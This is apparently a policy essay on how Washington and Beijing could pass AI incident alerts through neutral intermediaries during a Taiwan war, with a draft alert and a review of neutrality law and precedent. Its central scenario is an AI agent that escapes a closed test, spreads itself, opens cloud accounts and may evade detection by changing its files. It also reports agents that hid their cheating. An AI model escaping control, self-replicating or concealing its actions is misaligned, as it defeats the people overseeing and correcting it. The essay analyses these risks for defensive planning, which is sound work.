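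Vague warnings also did damage at home. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which apparently mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe the threat was. Bitcoin plunged that week. An enemy government would have fewer ways to find out what a vague warning meant, and more reason to assume the worst.

The Americans could prove that they had broken a code without revealing how. Chinese cryptographers could create a new key and ask them to recover its secret half. A correct answer would show that the attack was real. But the test would also show Beijing how strong American codebreaking was, and the companies' findings may not yet be good enough to pass it.

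#### Outside reviewers

Anthropic used outside reviewers for its separate findings on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several post-quantum standards. It shared the results privately with several cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30. The cryptographers published their response the same day in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They found that the new attack would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks on the current standards, and advised everyone to continue moving to post-quantum encryption.

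A group like the Cryptography Incident Review Group could check sensitive AI risk information for two enemies, reading the details in private and publishing only a conclusion. The review group's 21 members serve in a personal capacity and include researchers at the National University of Singapore and at EPFL in Lausanne. None are from a Chinese institution, so Beijing would have little reason to accept the group's word.

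The group's website appeared before its findings did, listing eminent members and promising a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, argues that people took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. If Swiss or Singaporean officials suddenly convened AI experts during a war, journalists and intelligence services would probably draw the same conclusion. That is another reason to choose such experts before a war and have them meet regularly.

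#### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, considers responsible disclosure essential when a finding threatens systems in use, particularly if engineers need time to prepare a defense (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because decades of open scrutiny have made cryptography strong, and because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument does not depend on that.

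Chinese progress supports her point about borders. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that on November 30 researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese AI models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. There is no sign that these are the weaknesses the American companies found, but they show that Chinese models can do related work.

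If Goldwasser is right, keeping a flaw secret from Beijing would give Washington only a temporary advantage. That weakens the case for secrecy in peacetime, but less so in a war, when a few months' lead might be all a belligerent wanted. American officials would probably warn Beijing about a flaw they could exploit only if it threatened the United States more than it helped.

### A draft alert about the spreading agent

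A runaway agent is a better subject for a message between enemies because Chinese engineers can look for it without knowing how it works internally. The alert below is an example for the opening case.

| Field | What Washington would write | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent left a closed test at an American company and is copying itself from computer to computer | The model's name and abilities, the purpose of the test, and how the agent got out |
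| When | The times of the escape and of its discovery, in universal time, with the time and version number of this alert | How the company noticed |
| How to recognize it | The hashes of its files, the network addresses it contacts, and typical actions such as opening new cloud accounts | Details of the flaw it spreads through, and anything American spies have seen on Chinese networks |
| What the sender is doing | The company has cut off the agent's accounts, and American cloud providers are deleting copies | Which American systems have copies, and which are still unrepaired |
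| What it asks | Search for the files and disconnect any machine that has them | Any request to shut down whole systems, run software or list infected machines |

The recognition field is the most important part of the alert. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August on a letter whose signatories expected AI models to carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones. If they are right, Chinese defenders would see AI software breaking into computers every week, so the alert needs exact details that match only this agent.

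The case for leaving out the model's name is less clear, because Chinese engineers who knew the model might predict what the agent would try next. But in September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, cited Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not accuse anyone of using either against China. Naming either model in an alert would seem to confirm his fears, so Washington would probably withhold the name until officials in Beijing had found the agent and asked for it.

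The draft also does not say that the escape was an accident. Washington would want to say so, but Chinese engineers cannot check the claim, and officials who doubted it might disregard the list of symptoms too. Washington could make the claim in a separate reassurance at the same meeting.

### The same alert by different routes

| Route | What would happen to the alert | Who else would see it |
|---|---|---|
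| Incident channel | It would arrive at once, word for word, if the line existed and someone answered | Nobody |
| Switzerland | Diplomats would deliver it unaltered, probably within hours, but could not answer questions about it | Swiss officials |
| Singapore | Diplomats would deliver it, and testers could look for the files on their own networks | Singaporean officials and testers |
| United Kingdom and the Network | Testers could correct the list of symptoms, if Washington let them see the logs | British officials, and perhaps other members |
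| UN panel | Members could assess the accident afterwards, as they did in 62 days for the Hugging Face breach | Everyone, once published |
| Safety Report | Its writers could discuss the accident in a later edition or update | Everyone, once published |
| WAICO | China hosts the organization, so the alert would reach Chinese officials, but through a body Washington has not joined | Officials of other member states |
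| Public announcement | Anyone could start searching at once | Everyone, possibly including the agent |

A private alert would give Chinese engineers time to search for an AI agent before it could react. If the symptoms were published, an agent with internet access could read them. The agents in the Hugging Face breach tried to hide their cheating, and an agent that found its own file names on a government website might change them. Cybersecurity agencies often publish the symptoms of ordinary malware, and with publication nobody has to trust a messenger.

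The list becomes harder to keep secret as the agent spreads. Once the agent has reached a dozen countries, thousands of engineers will need the list, and some will post it online. Washington would therefore do best to use the incident channel and a neutral messenger in the first hours, then publish the list when too many people know it to keep it secret. A reassurance could stay private throughout.

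The routes differ more in how they handle a reply than in how they deliver the first message. If Chinese engineers replied that the files were present but had different hashes, a Swiss diplomat could only carry the question back. British or Singaporean testers might recognize a new version of the agent, but Beijing might still prefer the slower diplomatic route to avoid showing the testers which Chinese networks the agent had reached.

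### Would the alert expose the sender to attack?

American commanders would have good reasons to object to sending the alert. It would reveal to Beijing that some American networks had been compromised, when Chinese forces might be deciding when to strike. It would also draw Chinese hackers' attention to an agent that had just beaten American defenses.

An alert that doesn't name the affected systems answers part of the objection. Beijing would learn that an accident had happened but not which systems it had affected, and it might notice the disruption anyway. The flaw through which the agent spreads is harder to hide, because Chinese engineers who captured a copy could watch it break into a test machine and work out how it did so. If the agent was already in China, the alert would save them some searching but reveal little that they could not find themselves. The alert would give away much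 more if the agent had not yet arrived, because they might not otherwise have known there was anything to look for.

Washington could therefore send the symptoms at once and details of the flaw later, after repairing the most important American systems. Until then, Chinese engineers could delete copies of the agent, but it could return through the same flaw. The delay should be short, because a reinfected Chinese network could reinfect American ones. A software company could remove the dilemma by releasing a fix to customers everywhere, but the fix would also show skilled attackers where the flaw was, and wartime sanctions might keep it from Chinese customers.

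A more serious problem arises if the agent carries its own weights, because every copy would then contain a working American frontier model, and an alert would tell Beijing how to find one on its own computers. Officials who worked hard in peacetime to keep such models from China might prefer to let the agent spread. A large model needs powerful hardware, so many copies would more likely be small programs that call a model running elsewhere. The company would have to establish which kind of agent it was before Washington could decide whether to send an alert. If the weights were loose in China, the better argument for sending one anyway would be that Chinese defenders would probably find them eventually, after the agent had done more damage in both countries.

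### Alerts as a weapon

Either belligerent could also send a false alert to make the enemy shut down healthy systems. In April 2010, an update from the security company McAfee accidentally made its antivirus program treat an essential Windows file as a virus. Computers running Windows XP at businesses and hospitals lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. The United States could cause similar failures on purpose by sending an alert that lists the hash of a file Chinese port computers need.

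Chinese engineers could defend themselves by first checking the list against machines they knew were clean. If it matched files there, they should suspect the list. They should also disconnect a few suspect computers and study them before touching the rest, and never run a program that came with an alert. These precautions take hours, which would be fast enough for most accidents, though perhaps not for an agent that was already switching off cranes.

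The design of the alert form can help prevent misuse. If the form allows only requests for a search, a sender cannot use it to get a port closed, and any alert that asked for more would look suspicious. This works only if both governments have agreed on the form beforehand and know what a normal alert looks like.

A belligerent that sent false alerts would no longer be believed when it sent true ones, which should deter it as long as it expects to need them. This deterrent would be weakest at the decisive moment of the war. On the morning of a landing on Taiwan, either side might give up its future credibility to confuse the other's networks for a day. Engineers should therefore be most careful with alerts that arrive just before or during a major operation, even though a real accident is as likely then as at any other time.

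False alerts could also be used for spying. Washington could warn of an invented agent, list files that exist only in a certain version of Chinese port software, and wait for Beijing to report finding them. The reply would reveal what software the ports ran and how quickly Chinese engineers could search it. The draft above therefore asks for no reply, but without one Washington would not know whether anyone had acted on a genuine alert, or whether the agent was still spreading through Chinese networks and back towards American ones.

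## What happens when third countries are pressed to take sides?

A go-between needs the consent of both belligerents, so a country could lose the role by giving either of them what it wanted. In the first week of a war over Taiwan, the United States would be asking other governments for airfields, ports and sanctions, and China would be warning them not to agree. If one belligerent stopped accepting a country as a go-between, an alert carried by that country could fail even if it were accurate, easy to check and safe to share.

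### What the law requires of a neutral state

Most of the written law of neutrality comes from two conventions that governments signed at The Hague in 1907. *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons*, which the International Committee of the Red Cross publishes, covers war on land. It forbids belligerents to move troops, munitions or supplies across a neutral state's territory, and forbids the neutral state to allow it.

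*Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library) contains the naval rules. A belligerent's warship may normally stay in a neutral port for no more than 24 hours. It may make only the repairs it needs to sail, and take on only enough fuel to reach its nearest home port. A neutral government may not supply war material to either side. It need not stop private companies from selling arms, but if it restricts them, it must treat both belligerents alike.

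Neither convention mentions economic sanctions or public criticism. *Optional but not qualified* cites the Swiss diplomat Paul Seger, who contrasts the everyday meaning of neutrality, not taking sides, with the much narrower legal one. The core of the legal meaning is refusing military help. A government can therefore impose sanctions without breaking the rules of neutrality and still look like an enemy to the side it sanctioned.

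Carrying an incident alert would hardly break these rules, since the land convention lets belligerents keep using a neutral state's telegraph and telephone cables. Passing on vulnerability details is harder to justify, because the naval convention bans the supply of "war material of any kind whatever," and a military hacker could use a software flaw, or a working copy of the runaway agent, as a weapon. This reading extends rules written for coal and cables, and no court appears to have ruled on it. A cautious foreign ministry might refuse to forward more than a list of symptoms.

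The conventions also might not apply as treaties. The United States ratified the land convention in 1909, according to the National Security Archive's *Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons in War on Land* (1907), and China's imperial government joined in 1910. But each convention applies only if every belligerent is a party. Britain signed both but never ratified them, so the treaties would cease to apply if British forces joined the war.

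Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Asia's Melian Moment* (2025) that many Asian countries are not parties to the convention either, but that lawyers generally consider the ban on using neutral territory binding on all states by custom. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, many European governments refused to let war supplies cross their territory, although none of the belligerents had ratified the convention. Governments often decide on political grounds, though. In 2003 the Turkish parliament kept American troops from invading Iraq through Turkey, while Saudi Arabia let the Americans direct operations from its bases but not launch airstrikes from them.

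A defense treaty may require an ally to give one belligerent the access to bases that neutrality requires it to refuse. Davis (2020) proposes resolving such clashes by analogy with the rules for conflicting treaties.

Some lawyers also argue that the UN Charter lets a neutral state help the victim of an attack, Swissinfo reports in connection with Ukraine. Nasu warns that this doctrine, called qualified neutrality, could work against Washington. Most governments endorse or at least acknowledge Beijing's claim to Taiwan, so some could call American intervention aggression and arm China while claiming to be neutral.

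### Switzerland's sanctions and Russia's refusal

When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Swiss government cited its neutrality and declined to apply EU sanctions directly, according to SwissCommunity's *Questions over Swiss neutrality*. On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it adopted the EU's sanctions. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality* (2022) defended the decision by distinguishing the law of neutrality, which bars military support for warring states, from neutrality policy, which Switzerland sets for itself. The government considered sanctions a matter of policy and therefore held that adopting them did not make Switzerland less neutral.

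Switzerland refused to let other countries pass Swiss-made war material to Ukraine, and European governments criticized it for that. Russia still did not accept it as neutral. Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine* reports that on August 10, 2022, Bern and Kyiv finished negotiating a mandate for Switzerland to act as Ukraine's protecting power in Russia, mainly so that Ukrainians there could get consular help. The next day Ivan Nechayev, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman, said that Switzerland had "lost the status of a neutral state" and could be neither a mediator nor a representative. He cited the sanctions and Swiss support for the Ukrainian government, according to DW's *Moscow* (2022).

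Russia did not apply this rule to arrangements it already had. Switzerland has represented Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia since 2009, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Russia* (2026) still listed both mandates in February 2026. Moscow lost nothing by turning down a new mandate, but ending the Georgian one would have left it without a representative in Tbilisi. Governments outside the conflict kept using Switzerland as a go-between. Mexico and Ecuador broke off relations in 2024, and Switzerland now represents each of them in the other's capital, according to the department's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980*.

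Geneva also remained usable as a venue for some time. Russian and Ukrainian delegations met there for American-brokered talks on February 17, 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By September, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, had ruled Switzerland out as a venue, saying that little was left of its neutrality and that it was in effect becoming an associate member of NATO (RT's *Грушко исключил Швейцарию как площадку для переговоров по Украине*, 2026). Yet on December 2 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, telephoned his Swiss counterpart, Ignazio Cassis, to discuss the Lugano ministerial meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (Lenta.ru, 2026). Switzerland chairs that organization this year, and Russia is a member.

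Turkey had the opposite experience. It belongs to NATO, and a Turkish company sold Ukraine armed drones, but the government did not join the Western sanctions. In July 2022 Russia signed an agreement on Ukrainian grain exports that Turkey and the UN had brokered. Sanctions may have angered Russia more than drones did, or Russia may have needed Turkey too much to reject it, since Russian trade and air travel increasingly went through Turkish ports and airports. Either way, legal neutrality had little effect on whom Russia accepted as a go-between.

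On September 27, 2026, more than 70% of Swiss voters and every canton rejected an initiative that would have barred sanctions on belligerents except those the UN imposes, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*. Since China can veto UN sanctions, the initiative would have assured Beijing that Switzerland could not join sanctions against it. Cassis said the government would go on deciding case by case (Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality*, 2026), so Beijing cannot know in advance whether Switzerland would join sanctions on China.

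### The pressure so far

In July 2025 the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, pressed Japanese and Australian officials to say what their countries would do in a war over Taiwan. Dawn's *US demands clarity from allies on their role in war over Taiwan*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that this surprised both governments, since the United States itself does not unconditionally guarantee Taiwan's defense. The request came during a quarrel over military spending, in which Tokyo canceled a meeting of foreign and defense ministers and Australia's prime minister publicly rejected Washington's demands (Chatham House's *US Indo-Pacific allies are unhappy about Trump's defence demands*, 2025). Neither country is a candidate go-between, but both belong to the Network, as do Britain and Singapore. If Japan and Australia promised to fight, Beijing would find it easier to treat the whole Network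 as an arm of the US alliance.

Beijing punishes governments that speak up for Taiwan. In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei." China downgraded diplomatic relations, and Lithuanian exporters could no longer clear goods through Chinese customs. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. Within two weeks China warned its citizens against traveling to Japan and stopped imports of Japanese seafood. A government that hoped to be a go-between would have to be careful about what it said on Taiwan long before a war.

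The United States has started to write alignment into trade agreements. The preamble to its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia lists "increased alignment on national and regional economic security matters" as a goal (text from The American Presidency Project). USTR's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions cooperation on export controls and "complementary actions" against third parties' unfair trade policies.

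Malaysian politicians disagree about what Article 5.1 of their country's trade agreement with the United States requires. Azmin Ali, an opposition leader and former trade minister, said it would force Malaysia to block Chinese imports whenever Washington did. The trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, replied that Malaysia had to act only if necessary and only on concerns the two countries share (The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed 'act of surrender' amid sovereignty concerns*). He also denied that the clause required Malaysia to comply with American sanctions on other countries, according to Bernama's *Malaysia-US Reciprocal Trade Agreement Safeguards National Economic Interests, Security*. In a war, Washington would presumably insist on Azmin's broader reading. If a go-between had signed a similar clause, Washington could cite it to demand the kind of sanctions that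 lost Switzerland its role in Moscow.

#### Pax Silica and WAICO

Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Tanner and colleagues report that ten of them had just joined, including Germany, the Netherlands, the European Union, Panama and Kazakhstan. Singapore and the United Kingdom were in the first group in December 2025. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

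The Pax Silica declaration does not bind its signatories, but the practical work could matter more. The State Department plans to fund a system, beginning in Panama's ports, that speeds up shipments of chips and minerals whose origin it can verify. It would connect with the tracking systems that customs offices and shippers already use. In a war, a system like this could show Washington which partners were still supplying China.

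WAICO, founded in Shanghai three weeks after that summit, is China's rival grouping. Its 29 founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia, Cameroon and Kazakhstan, according to the China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, although WAICO is outside the UN system. At the conference that followed, Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centers with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

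Public accounts of WAICO mention no duty to restrict trade with the United States and no procedure for AI incidents. It would probably survive a war intact, since it depends mainly on Chinese support, but Washington could not regard it as a go-between. Some of its members might be able to fill that role. Pakistan, for example, mediated between Washington and Tehran in 2026, a few months before it joined WAICO.

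Kazakhstan signed up to both groups within a month, so joining one does not yet rule out joining the other. Tran still thinks staying unaligned has become "increasingly difficult," because trade, technology and finance now tie most countries to both powers. In a war, each power would have reason to start asking its partners to leave the other's group.

### How long each candidate would last

The table gives a best guess for each candidate, based on peacetime commitments and on what happened to go-betweens in other wars. The evidence is indirect because none of the candidates has been through a US–China war under present-day conditions.

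| Candidate | Event that would probably end its usefulness | What might outlast that event |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | American forces fly combat or supply missions from British bases | Checking Chinese warnings for Washington |
| Singapore | American warships use its port to supply the war | Searching its own networks and publishing what it finds |
| Switzerland | It joins sanctions on China | Mandates already in force, and notes handed over in Bern |
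| UN | Its leadership backs one side's war, or Washington expels China's UN mission | The next Secretary-General's good offices |

#### The United Kingdom

Britain hosts American aircraft at bases in eastern England and on Diego Garcia, a joint base in the Indian Ocean within bomber range of Asia. Letting them fly missions against China from these bases would break the Hague rules on neutral territory, even if no British forces fought. Under the 2021 AUKUS pact, which is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, British and American submarines are due to rotate through a base near Perth from 2027. Beijing would find it hard to regard a British submarine based there as neutral.

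Britain might try to limit its part in a US–China war. In the 2026 war with Iran, it first refused to let the United States use its bases, then allowed flights that it called defensive. China would be unlikely to care whether Britain called its help defensive, and it could not see the most important help, which is intelligence sharing. Britain shares intelligence with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes partnership, so anything Chinese engineers told British officials might reach an American targeting officer.

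The institute's testers could still help Washington judge a Chinese warning relayed by another country. Their help would also benefit Beijing, though Beijing might never know about it.

#### Singapore

Singapore's trouble would come from its port. A 1990 agreement gives American forces access, and in 2019 the two governments extended it to 2035. A US Navy logistics command works there. Nasu lists Singapore with Australia, Japan and the Philippines as places where the American military would need assured access in a long war.

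If Singapore followed the custom of neutrality, it would have to send American warships away within about a day and stop them from using the port as a base. It is not a treaty ally, so no defense treaty would oblige it to let them stay. Washington would be angry but would still need someone to talk to Beijing. If Singapore let the ships stay, Beijing could immediately reject it as a messenger and might consider the port a target. Closing the port to both navies therefore looks like the better way to remain a go-between, though Singapore would care much more about the risk of permanently losing American protection.

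China has been Singapore's largest partner in goods trade since 2013, and it has shown that it will put pressure on Singapore. In November 2016, Hong Kong customs officers seized nine Singaporean armored vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan and held them for two months. Singapore got them back without ending its training in Taiwan.

Singapore's leaders say repeatedly that they do not want to choose between the two powers, but they do take positions. In 2022 Singapore imposed its own sanctions on Russia, arguing that small states depend on the rule against invading neighbors, and Moscow put it on the same list of "unfriendly" countries as Switzerland. Singapore does not recognize Taiwan as a state, so it would have grounds for treating a Taiwan war differently, though some of its citizens and most of its Western partners would call that hypocrisy.

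If Beijing stopped accepting messages from Singapore, Singaporean engineers could still publish the symptoms of any copy of the agent they found on their own networks.

#### Switzerland

A war in Asia would put no foreign troops on Swiss soil, so economic pressure would decide whether Switzerland took sides. The EU is by far its largest trading partner, and the United States showed its leverage in August 2025 by putting a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, which it agreed that November to cut to 15%. If both sanctioned China, the Swiss government would find it hard not to join them.

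Switzerland would have some time to decide, because EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 members, several of which depend heavily on trade with China. It could also do what it did in 2014, when it only stopped others from using Switzerland to get around EU sanctions on Russia. It has taken only partial measures against Iran, and Iran has let it keep its mandate as a protecting power. This middle course attracts criticism. After the EU put Iran's Revolutionary Guard on its terrorist list on January 29, 2026, Switzerland came under pressure to follow, and the political scientist Ali Fathollah-Nejad told Swissinfo that neutrality in such a case could look like siding with the wrong party.

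Russia refused a mandate that came after the sanctions but kept one that came before them, which suggests a precaution. Washington and Beijing could agree in peacetime that Switzerland would represent the United States in China if the embassies closed. To reject Switzerland later, Beijing would then have to cancel an arrangement it had accepted, which is more visible than declining an offer. One Russian example is thin support for this, but the agreement would require little of either government.

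#### The United Nations

The United States and China can both veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not stop the war or order anyone to report an AI accident. They also pay about 42% of the UN's regular budget, the United States 22% and China 20%. The UN is already short of money, and in January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse." A Secretary-General's phone calls cost almost nothing, but the staff who support the UN panel are more exposed to funding cuts.

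The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but governments have pressured them in wartime. During the Korean War, Secretary-General Trygve Lie dismissed Americans on his staff who had refused to answer US investigators' questions about communism. In a US–China war, each side would suspect the other's nationals on the UN staff, and a Secretary-General who received a secret alert might have to keep it from both countries' nationals.

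Lie's career shows how the office can lose its usefulness. He strongly supported the UN military action in Korea, and the Soviet Union vetoed his reappointment in 1950. When the General Assembly extended his term, Moscow refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in November 1952. Beijing received his successor, Hammarskjöld, little more than two years later, although the Assembly had formally accused China of aggression in 1951. Condemnation by the Assembly alone has done less harm. It deplored Russia's invasion of Ukraine in March 2022, and Guterres said the invasion violated the Charter, but Russia still signed the grain agreement with him that July.

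The UN also has an unusual advantage because China's mission to it is in New York. If the two countries closed their embassies, the UN headquarters agreement would still oblige the United States to let Chinese diplomats stay there. Washington could then deliver an alert to the mission by hand within hours, without going through a third country's foreign ministry. American officials have long used North Korea's UN mission as a channel to Pyongyang. But the Chinese mission would be on enemy territory, and its link to Beijing would depend on American networks or on whatever radio equipment it was allowed. The United States has also refused visas to people trying to attend UN meetings, so Beijing could not count on the mission lasting through a long war.

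### The neutral commission in Korea

The Korean armistice let each side pick its own neutral nations, so the two sides did not have to find one acceptable to both. The UN Command picked Switzerland and Sweden, and the Chinese and North Koreans picked Poland and Czechoslovakia. The Chinese and North Koreans had first proposed the Soviet Union, but the UN Command refused. The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two communist governments allied with Moscow qualified.

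Inspection teams were to watch five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, counting the soldiers and weapons that came through. Other teams could travel to investigate reported violations. Each team had as many Swiss and Swedish officers as Polish and Czech ones, so neither pair could outvote the other, and they submitted separate findings when they disagreed. The Swiss and the Swedes complained that North Korean officials showed them little. The South Korean government accused the Poles and Czechs of spying, and in 1955 crowds besieged the inspectors' quarters to demand that they leave. After the UN Command expelled the teams from the South the following year, the commission lost its main task in the North as well.

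The four delegations stayed in the truce village of Panmunjom for nearly four decades. They met regularly, and each kept in touch with the side that had chosen it. After the Cold War ended, Czechoslovakia and Poland, the two neutrals North Korea had chosen, elected governments that wanted to join the West. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor and expelled the delegation. It expelled the Poles in February 1995. Swiss and Swedish officers still serve on the southern side, but North Korea reportedly stopped collecting the commission's reports.

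The commission failed within three years at judging whether either side was cheating, but it lasted much longer as a point of contact. A paired go-between for AI would probably have the same strengths, so it should pass alerts between the two sides and leave the judging to others. The expulsions of the 1990s also show that each member can stay only while it remains friendly with the side that picked it.

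### Two go-betweens instead of one

A single neutral go-between has to stay acceptable to both belligerents while each presses it to choose. This pressure does less harm to a pair of go-betweens that have already taken opposite sides. Each country in the pair needs the trust of only one belligerent, as long as the two countries keep talking to each other.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that in the first month of a war each belligerent independently has a 30% chance of rejecting a given neutral. The neutral would remain usable with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Now suppose that each member of a pair has a 95% chance of keeping its own side's trust, and that there is an 80% chance that the two countries are still in contact. The pair would remain usable with probability 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.72. If the two routes failed independently, setting up both would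 leave at least one open about 86% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a blockade or a wave of sanctions could disrupt both.

The weak point is the contact between the two partners. Britain and Pakistan, the chain that might help each side believe the other, could find it hard to cooperate if Britain were at war with China, Pakistan's closest ally. Singapore and Indonesia might do better. They are neighbors and fellow members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional group, and would want to keep the fighting away from the straits between them. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and has engineers who can test AI. Indonesia belongs to WAICO, and Nasu expects it to stay out of a great-power war. But it has less technical capacity than Singapore and has its own maritime disputes with China.

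The United States and China would have to agree on the two messenger countries in advance. Neither would want to announce that it was choosing messengers for a war, but they could name the two countries in the incident channel's rules as a backup for technical failures. If nobody answered an alert within two hours, for example, the rules might let the sender deliver it to either of two named foreign ministries, which would pass it on unopened.

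### Why a belligerent might leave one channel alone

In early 1945 the Allies pressed Switzerland to cut its economic ties with Germany. An American delegation under Lauchlin Currie went to Bern in February, and on March 8 the Swiss agreed to freeze German assets and restrict trade. Berlin still let the Swiss go on representing the United States and Britain in Germany. Switzerland was also looking after the interests of German prisoners in American and British camps, and Germany would have lost that protection if it had broken off relations with the Swiss.

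Russia in 2022 had little to lose by comparison, because it could reach Kyiv through Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and sometimes directly. *As Middle East conflict rages, Swiss tradition of uniting adversaries is changing* (Zhang, 2026) places Switzerland's good offices in an era of "competing mediators." A belligerent seems more willing to tolerate an unfriendly messenger when it has no substitute and its own people depend on the arrangement. The two cases come from very different wars, but the reasoning is simple enough to apply to AI.

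A channel for AI alerts protects the side that receives the warning. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so an escaped agent would more likely be American, and China would more likely need the warning. Beijing would therefore have a good reason to keep the channel open. Washington would want it open so that, before China retaliated, it could tell Beijing that an escape was not an attack. These different motives may make the channel more durable, since neither side would have to value the other's safety.

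Leaving a channel alone also carries risks. The enemy can use it to spread false alarms or to probe, and leaders may look weak if the public learns of it. Both risks are smaller if the channel carries very little. Russia and Ukraine have exchanged thousands of prisoners during their war, many of them through the United Arab Emirates, while rejecting each other's terms for peace. A prisoner exchange benefits both governments on the same day, whereas an AI alert benefits the receiver at once and gives the sender only the hope of being told next time. A belligerent whose own systems had never failed might therefore see no reason to keep the channel open.
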